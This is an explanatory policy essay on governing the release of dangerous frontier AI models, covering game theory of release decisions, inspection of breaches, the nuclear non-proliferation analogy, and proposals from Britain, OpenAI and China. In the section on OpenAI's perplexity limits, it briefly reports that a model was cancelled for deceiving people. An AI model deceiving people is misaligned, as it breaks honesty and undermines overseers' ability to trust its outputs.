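"Licensing in practice" fairly describes how the largest American developers now release models, though the public evidence is only a few cases. The government approved GPT-5.6 within 12 days and has not publicly announced a permanent ban on any model. Its power also has large gaps. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models and was never meant for Chinese developers. A company that never intends to release a model may have no reason to submit it.

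Foreign governments don't know how the framework affects them, because the administration has kept it secret since finishing it in August. In November the administration refused to give key documents to a nonprofit despite an agreement reached after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked whether the rules prevent companies from sharing models with other governments. If they do, even the British institute needs Washington's permission to access models before release.

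### National models, pooled demand and negotiated access

Many politicians responded to the shutdown by calling for AI models of their own. The Commission had already published a plan on 3 June, nine days before the American order. It aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and foresees €422 billion of investment in chips, computing and software over a decade, though the Commission had not settled how to finance it. Under the proposed rules, only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

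A European frontier model would protect Europe from an American order restricting access, but it would take years to build and would not make dangerous capabilities safer to share. If the model could do what Mythos does, European officials would have to decide which banks, neighbours and poorer countries could use it. Building it would also add another frontier developer that could wrongly release a dangerous model.

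Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points was worth the cost of a race, and suggested that Europe build smaller and more efficient models instead. Closing the gap probably isn't worth it for translating documents or answering citizens' questions. But the gap can be much larger for the skills that developers withhold, as it was when British and American testers tried Kimi K3 on browser flaws.

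A cheaper precaution is to keep a good open model ready to run on computers in the country. The model would be a few months behind the frontier, but it would limit the damage from a shutdown. A hospital, for example, could keep working if its usual AI service disappeared overnight.

Countries could also act together. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. Countries could pool their purchases too. If 15 countries each provided 2% of a developer's revenue, together they could threaten to withdraw 30% of it. A group of that size could demand advance notice of changes and the right to test new models.

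Sharing expertise may be the most useful form of cooperation for small states. If 20 countries split the cost of a £100 million institute, each would pay £5 million. A developer might trust the institute's team with its strongest model, and the team could test the software and languages that matter to the members. But the members would have to agree on who hears first about a newly discovered flaw, and a leak from any one of them could end access for all of them.

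Negotiated access is the quickest option, and it is how the EU got Mythos 5. The Commission's new plan on cybersecurity and AI includes a blueprint for organising access and choosing trusted users, so the next agency could wait less time than ENISA did. Britain's experience suggests that technical skill helps a government negotiate, although its institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release. Either the company or the government that regulates it can end such an arrangement. Even a firm contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running in a London hospital on 12 June, because the company had to obey the order. Britain would have needed a commitment from Washington to keep the model running.

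## Could international agreement make restriction the safest default?

A promise from the US government could have kept Claude Fable 5 running in London, but it would have protected only one ally's access to one country's models. Countries could also use a broader agreement to decide which models nobody should release. Özcan and colleagues suggested that restriction might be the safest course, especially with "multilateral consensus", but they did not explain how consensus would make it safer.

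An international agreement could make restriction the default by keeping any model above an agreed capability threshold restricted until someone showed that releasing it was safe. Such an agreement might lead fewer developers to release what others withhold, and might improve judgements about which models are dangerous. People without access might also accept the restriction more readily if their own governments had helped to write the rules.

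### What consensus gives without enforcement

An international agreement can improve judgements about a model's risks even if it carries no penalties. Experts from many countries can correct each other's blind spots, and most of them have nothing to gain from selling the model. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which the British government coordinated, drew on expert delegations from 30 countries. Özcan and colleagues cited it when they described a broad consensus that future models would very probably help moderately skilled people do things such as create new pathogens and automate cyberattacks.

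Experts can agree on a general danger and still disagree about what to do. Özcan and colleagues compared a US National Academies of Sciences report on biological misuse with one from the research organisation RAND. Both found that existing AI could not create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. The National Academies studied specialised design tools and mentioned general-purpose models only as a possible future concern. RAND studied general-purpose models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance. A government could cite the first report to justify watching and waiting, and the second to justify acting now.

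An agreement to restrict a model gets its legitimacy from the participation of the countries it affects. Approval by 40 governments does not help a hospital in Nairobi that cannot use the model. But if Kenya was one of the 40, its government could have examined the evidence, argued against the restriction and bargained for something in return. That bargain would need enforcement too, because the countries that have the models might not keep their side of it.

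The main weakness of agreement alone is that developers can break it. A shared rule would counter the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, but only if developers obeyed it even when they privately thought a model was safe. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. There is no penalty for breaking the promise. Anthropic has since dropped the promise to pause from its own policy.

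### A game with two developers

A simple game shows why such promises are fragile. Developers A and B each have a model that would be risky to release. The illustrative numbers below represent everything each developer cares about, including profit and safety.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 5 each | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| A releases | A gets 7, B gets 1 | 2 each |

Both developers do better if both withhold than if both release. But if B withholds, A gets 5 by withholding and 7 by releasing, because it wins B's customers. If B releases, A gets 1 by withholding and 2 by releasing. Releasing is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B, so both release and each get 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither developer is careless or wrong about the risk.

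Now suppose a developer that releases its model has a probability p of being detected and facing a penalty F, so its expected punishment is pF. Releasing while the other developer withholds is then worth 7 − pF, which is less than the 5 from withholding if pF exceeds 2. Releasing while the other also releases is worth 2 − pF, which is less than the 1 from withholding if pF exceeds 1. So once expected punishment exceeds 2, withholding is better whatever the other developer does. A penalty just above 2 is enough if inspectors detect every release, but it has to exceed 20 if they detect one in ten, and a government may be unwilling to punish its own leading company so severely.

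Weak enforcement can reward the bolder developer. If the expected punishment is 1.5, a developer whose rival withholds gets 5.5 by releasing and 5 by withholding. If the rival releases, the developer gets 0.5 by also releasing and 1 by withholding. The stable outcome is therefore for one to release and the other to withhold.

Persuasion can sometimes replace punishment. Suppose a joint assessment convinces both developers that a release would also harm the company responsible, so that releasing alone is worth only 4. Each would then do whatever it expected the other to do, so they would need assurance about each other's plans more than the threat of a fine. Persuasion is more likely to work when the danger is loss of control, because the developer could be among the first victims, whereas misuse mostly harms strangers.

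Developers also face this choice with each new generation of models, so each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. Let d be the value a developer places on the next round relative to the present one. Withholding every time is worth 5/(1 − d). Cheating brings 7 now and 2 in every later round, which is worth 7 + 2d/(1 − d). Withholding is at least as good if d is 0.4 or more. But the threat fails if cheating gives one developer a permanent lead, or if the released model does so much damage that later rounds no longer matter.

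### What could inspectors detect?

The chance of detection depends on what the agreement forbids.

| Breach | Possible evidence | Difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Anyone can find the file | Very easy, but nobody can recall the copies |
| Opening a hosted model to the public | Anyone can sign up and test it | Easy, and the developer can reverse it |
| Giving a few customers secret access | Contracts, leaks, reports from employees | Hard |
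| Training a model above an agreed limit | Chip shipments, power use, inspections of data centres | Moderate for large projects |
| Using such a model internally | Company records, evaluators inside the company | Hard without the company's cooperation |
| Stealing a model's weights | Security records | Very hard |

A rule about public release is much easier to police than a rule about development or internal use. But with open weights, detecting a breach can't undo it, so the threat of a penalty has to deter developers from releasing the weights at all. Inspectors also have to show that the model was above the threshold, and a developer could dispute their tests.

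The most promising evidence about training comes from hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that governments track high-end AI chips by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and adding features that report a chip's location. This would show where large amounts of computing power are, but not whether their owners are training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. For that, inspectors would need the data centre's records or colleagues inside the company. A limit based on computing power would also become less reliable as developers learned to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

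Hendrycks and colleagues also described a kind of enforcement that needs no treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage such projects, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. In the game, sabotage would be a very large penalty. But a state could mistake a rival's ordinary training for a bid for dominance and start a conflict. Sabotage is also a poor way to enforce a rule about release, because destroying a data centre doesn't remove weights that people have already downloaded.

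### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known attempt to keep a dangerous technology in few hands by agreement. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and are promised help from countries able to provide it. The five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their arsenals but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

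A similar bargain for AI would offer countries supervised use of frontier models in return for a promise not to build or spread unrestricted ones. Hospitals and universities in member countries could get hosted access, and their governments could get early warning of software flaws and help setting up an AI security institute. Without such benefits, a country would get little in return for its promise.

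The IAEA has also dealt with a problem much like the one the US order of June 2026 exposed. Since 2019, it has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. A country whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons can buy from the reserve if it meets the agency's conditions. An AI equivalent might be a data centre in a neutral country that keeps a recent model running for members that lose access. But the developer's government would have to allow the weights to be exported, and the data centre would be an attractive target for thieves.

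The treaty's record is mixed but fairly good. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American protection also persuaded some allies that they did not need their own weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, and that failure led the IAEA to seek wider powers.

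An agreement on open weights could not survive as many exceptions as the nuclear treaty has. That treaty still limits how many countries have the bomb, even though Pakistan built one outside it. A ban on dangerous open weights would fail as soon as one developer, inside or outside the agreement, published a dangerous model, because everyone could then download it.

Nuclear material is also easier to monitor than AI chips and models. Hendrycks and colleagues compared AI chips to uranium because both are scarce physical inputs that governments can track. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and inspectors can weigh it. Chips have no comparable threshold, and companies use millions of them for harmless work. A finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, and its weights fit on a few disks.

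Peaceful access is also harder to separate from dangerous access with AI than with nuclear power. Most reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, which cannot explode in a bomb, so a supplier can hand it over with some confidence. A country that received Claude Fable's weights could remove the safeguards and have Mythos, so the supplier would have to host the model and keep the weights. The recipient would then depend on its supplier every day, whereas a country with a nuclear reactor can store fuel for years.

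The nuclear bargain has also caused lasting resentment, because the five recognised nuclear states still have their weapons more than half a century later and the other members cannot force them to disarm. Countries asked to accept restrictions on AI could reasonably want an enforceable right to the benefits and a date on which the restrictions end or go to a new vote.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

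No international agreement in force prevents a company from releasing a dangerous model. The best-known summit declarations state general principles. In 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged at Bletchley Park in England that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025 had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign. It endorsed open-source AI, and Özcan and colleagues criticised it for not addressing the particular problems of the most advanced models.

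Several governments' AI security institutes also belong to an international network, which Özcan and colleagues saw as a way to develop common tests. They noted that the members have different priorities. Britain's institute concentrated on frontier risks and Singapore's on particular applications, while the American institute's direction was uncertain in 2025. A year later, the British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 together. But an institute that finds a model dangerous has no power to stop its release in another country.

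The United States and China took a small step in September 2026, when they agreed after a summit in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on risks and benefits. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as did Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) used the word AI instead.

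In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but cited experts who thought such working groups could prevent problems from escalating. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), President Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while President Xi said AI must develop under human control. The channel could help the two governments contain an accident, but it doesn't commit either to withhold a model.

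Britain wants to go further when it leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
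- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The last of these could justify restricting a model, but the announcement does not specify which models or release tiers. The third would improve the chance of detecting a breach if every member let evaluators in. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had just warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and said there was no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

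Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. But Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, described American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight schedule. The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, so the most important developers' governments are members. It works by consensus and cannot fine anyone, so members would have to enforce an agreement through their own laws.

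### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the day of Burnham's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so that humans stay in control. Downes (2026) quoted its two principles: "evolving limits" on that capability, and a requirement that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. In an earlier essay, OpenAI's leaders had warned that applying similar standards to much weaker technology could weaken oversight of the most powerful systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

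Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually appear in a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower score is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve, so it is easier to write into a rule than the ability to build a weapon.

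Perplexity is also easy to misuse. Two models' scores are comparable only on the same text, and a developer that knows the text in advance can train on it. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity does not measure honesty either, so a limit on it could have allowed GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled for deceiving people.

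Constantin noted that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal did tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do. A limit that rises only when safeguards improve is still a limit, so Downes's description of the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" is too harsh on the idea itself. But in the game above, the expected punishment for breaking a rule is zero when there is no inspector and no penalty.

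OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and said that its own September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". The proposal also does not cover who may use a model below the limit, so release would need separate rules.

### China's draft controls

China's draft export controls are more enforceable than any of these proposals, because one government can impose them on companies under its jurisdiction. On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Companies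 could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

Some of the reasons given are about safety. The banned exports include AI-driven generation of malicious code, according to 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). In that report, the commerce ministry said it wanted to keep technology from getting out of control or spreading improperly, and that the rules did not target any particular country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) linked the proposal to Chinese worries about cyberattacks after Anthropic's Mythos, but also to China's technology contest with Washington.

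The draft is lenient towards open models. The notice from China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. AsiaOne reported that open-source exports would get simpler licensing, and that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps. The controls therefore distinguish between hosting a model and letting people download it, whereas the US order in June denied foreigners even hosted use.

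Companies must already register covered exports while the ministry prepares the final rules. By 22 October, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration gives Beijing advance notice of releases, and a licensing system would let it refuse some of them. In principle, the ban on malicious-code technology could cover a general model that writes exploits, though existing public copies of GLM-5.3 would be exempt.

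China has commercial reasons not to refuse releases often. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, reported that Xi reaffirmed the country's commitment to open-source AI in July while calling for new laws and systems to monitor risks. The firm thought Beijing saw the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to get other countries using Chinese technology. In the game's terms, China's reward for releasing alone could be much higher than 7. An agreement would have to offer China something comparable or impose a penalty for defecting that is large enough to offset that reward.

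### Why domestic rules may not be enough

Amodei's case for slowing AI down relies mainly on domestic law, including his proposed waiting period. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thought domestic law could not make the risks very small. He argued that developers would need many years to learn with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so an American slowdown long enough to work would let China overtake the United States. Only an agreement that slowed both countries would give developers enough time.

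The conclusion follows if the premises are right. If the safety research needed three years and the American lead were six months, slowing down alone could provide at most a sixth of the time needed. Nobody can yet test the judgement that the research will take many years, and Amodei is more optimistic. But evidence that Chinese open models trail the closed frontier by months supports the claim that the lead is short.

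The argument applies better to a model that could help someone design a pandemic pathogen than to the models that companies withheld in 2026 because of their hacking skills. With those models, one company's restriction gave defenders useful time even without an agreement.

Lifland proposed that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Under his plan, if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the country would resume as slowly as it can without losing and try to slow China by other means. Pausing first is risky because a country that stops alone gets the worst result in the game. But a pause that carried no risk would be a weak signal, and the plan limits the loss by allowing research to resume. Amodei opposes such a pause.

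Lifland also prefers limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research over blocking models above a capability threshold. Such limits suit an international agreement because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can agree on how dangerous a model is. But the limits would not stop a country from publishing a model it has already trained.

### A cartel, a frozen rule or a shared mistake

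Countries without frontier models may see any agreement as a way for the powerful to keep AI for themselves. Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025) reported that China's foreign ministry objected to American controls on AI exports, saying that AI should not become "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* states more generally that a safer future is one in which power is widely distributed and more people can help make the world resilient. Companies that agreed among themselves to withhold products would also risk breaking competition law.

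These objections are good reasons for governments to write the rules and for countries without developers to have votes, but not for giving everyone the weights of a model that helps people make weapons. Poor countries with weak hospitals could suffer most from its misuse. An agreement becomes more like a cartel the further it goes beyond preventing such dangers, for instance if it restricts models for having ordinary office skills or lets members use withheld models to compete with everyone else.

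Rules can also become outdated. Özcan and colleagues described formal standards bodies as too slow for AI. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first added to its lists of controlled substances in November 2019, when they included the Novichok nerve agents, 20 months after an attacker used one in Salisbury, England. AI developers release several generations of models in that time. A threshold set in April 2026 to keep Mythos Preview's skills scarce would have made little sense by December, when people could download models with similar skills.

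The agreement could set only the procedure and leave the thresholds to a technical committee that meets every few months. The organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention has a Scientific Advisory Board that regularly assesses new developments, and Özcan and colleagues suggested building something similar into AI security institutes. But letting the committee change thresholds faster gives it more power, and governments may hesitate to let experts decide what their largest companies can sell.

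The hardest objection to answer is that everyone may agree and be wrong. If 30 institutes rely on the same flawed test, they all make the same mistake. Without a rule, developers try different things, and some of the mistakes come to light. A mistaken restriction could delay medicines everywhere, and a mistaken approval could lead every member to release similar models at once.

A mistaken restriction is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken release of weights, which is some reason to make restriction the default for the most dangerous models. This reason is weaker for hosted models, because the provider can withdraw them. Reversibility also helps only if someone has the evidence and the authority to lift the restriction. Members of an agreement could reduce the chance of a shared mistake by requiring institutes to use different tests and publish dissenting opinions.

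### Terms for a fairer restriction

Sharing benefits would make an agreement fairer and harder to leave. Suppose a country values membership at 3 and staying outside, where it can use any open model, at 4. It will stay outside. But if members also get hosted access, early security fixes and computing for research, together worth 2, membership is worth 5 and the country will join. These benefits would have to be legal rights, because they would be worth much less if a company or a single government could withdraw them overnight. Developers, through a levy, or the richer members would have to pay for them.

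The rules for reviewing a restriction should depend on the danger it addresses. A restriction on hacking skills could expire after six months unless members renewed it, because defenders can use that time to prepare and competitors are likely to catch up. For Mythos Preview, the first review would have come in October 2026, about six weeks after the release of GLM-5.3, and members could have asked whether the restriction still kept any hacking skills from criminals. A restriction on help with designing pandemics should continue until members vote to lift it, since an accidental expiry could do irreversible harm. Members should still re-examine the evidence on a fixed date so that the restriction doesn't continue out of habit.

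Joint evaluation would give excluded countries a say in whether a model should be restricted. Testers from several institutes, including some from countries with no frontier developer, could examine the unfiltered model on the company's own computers. Each could bring tests for its own languages and infrastructure, and double-blind methods could keep the questions secret. Özcan and colleagues also suggested that institutes could work with intelligence agencies and turn classified findings into guidance for other countries, although those countries would have to trust the conclusions without seeing the evidence.

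Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's testers into its leading companies soon. They could begin by testing open-weight models, which both can already download, and compare results before discussing models that only one of them has. If they could not agree on how dangerous Kimi K3.1 Pro is when both can run it, they would have little hope of agreeing about a model that one side had to describe to the other.
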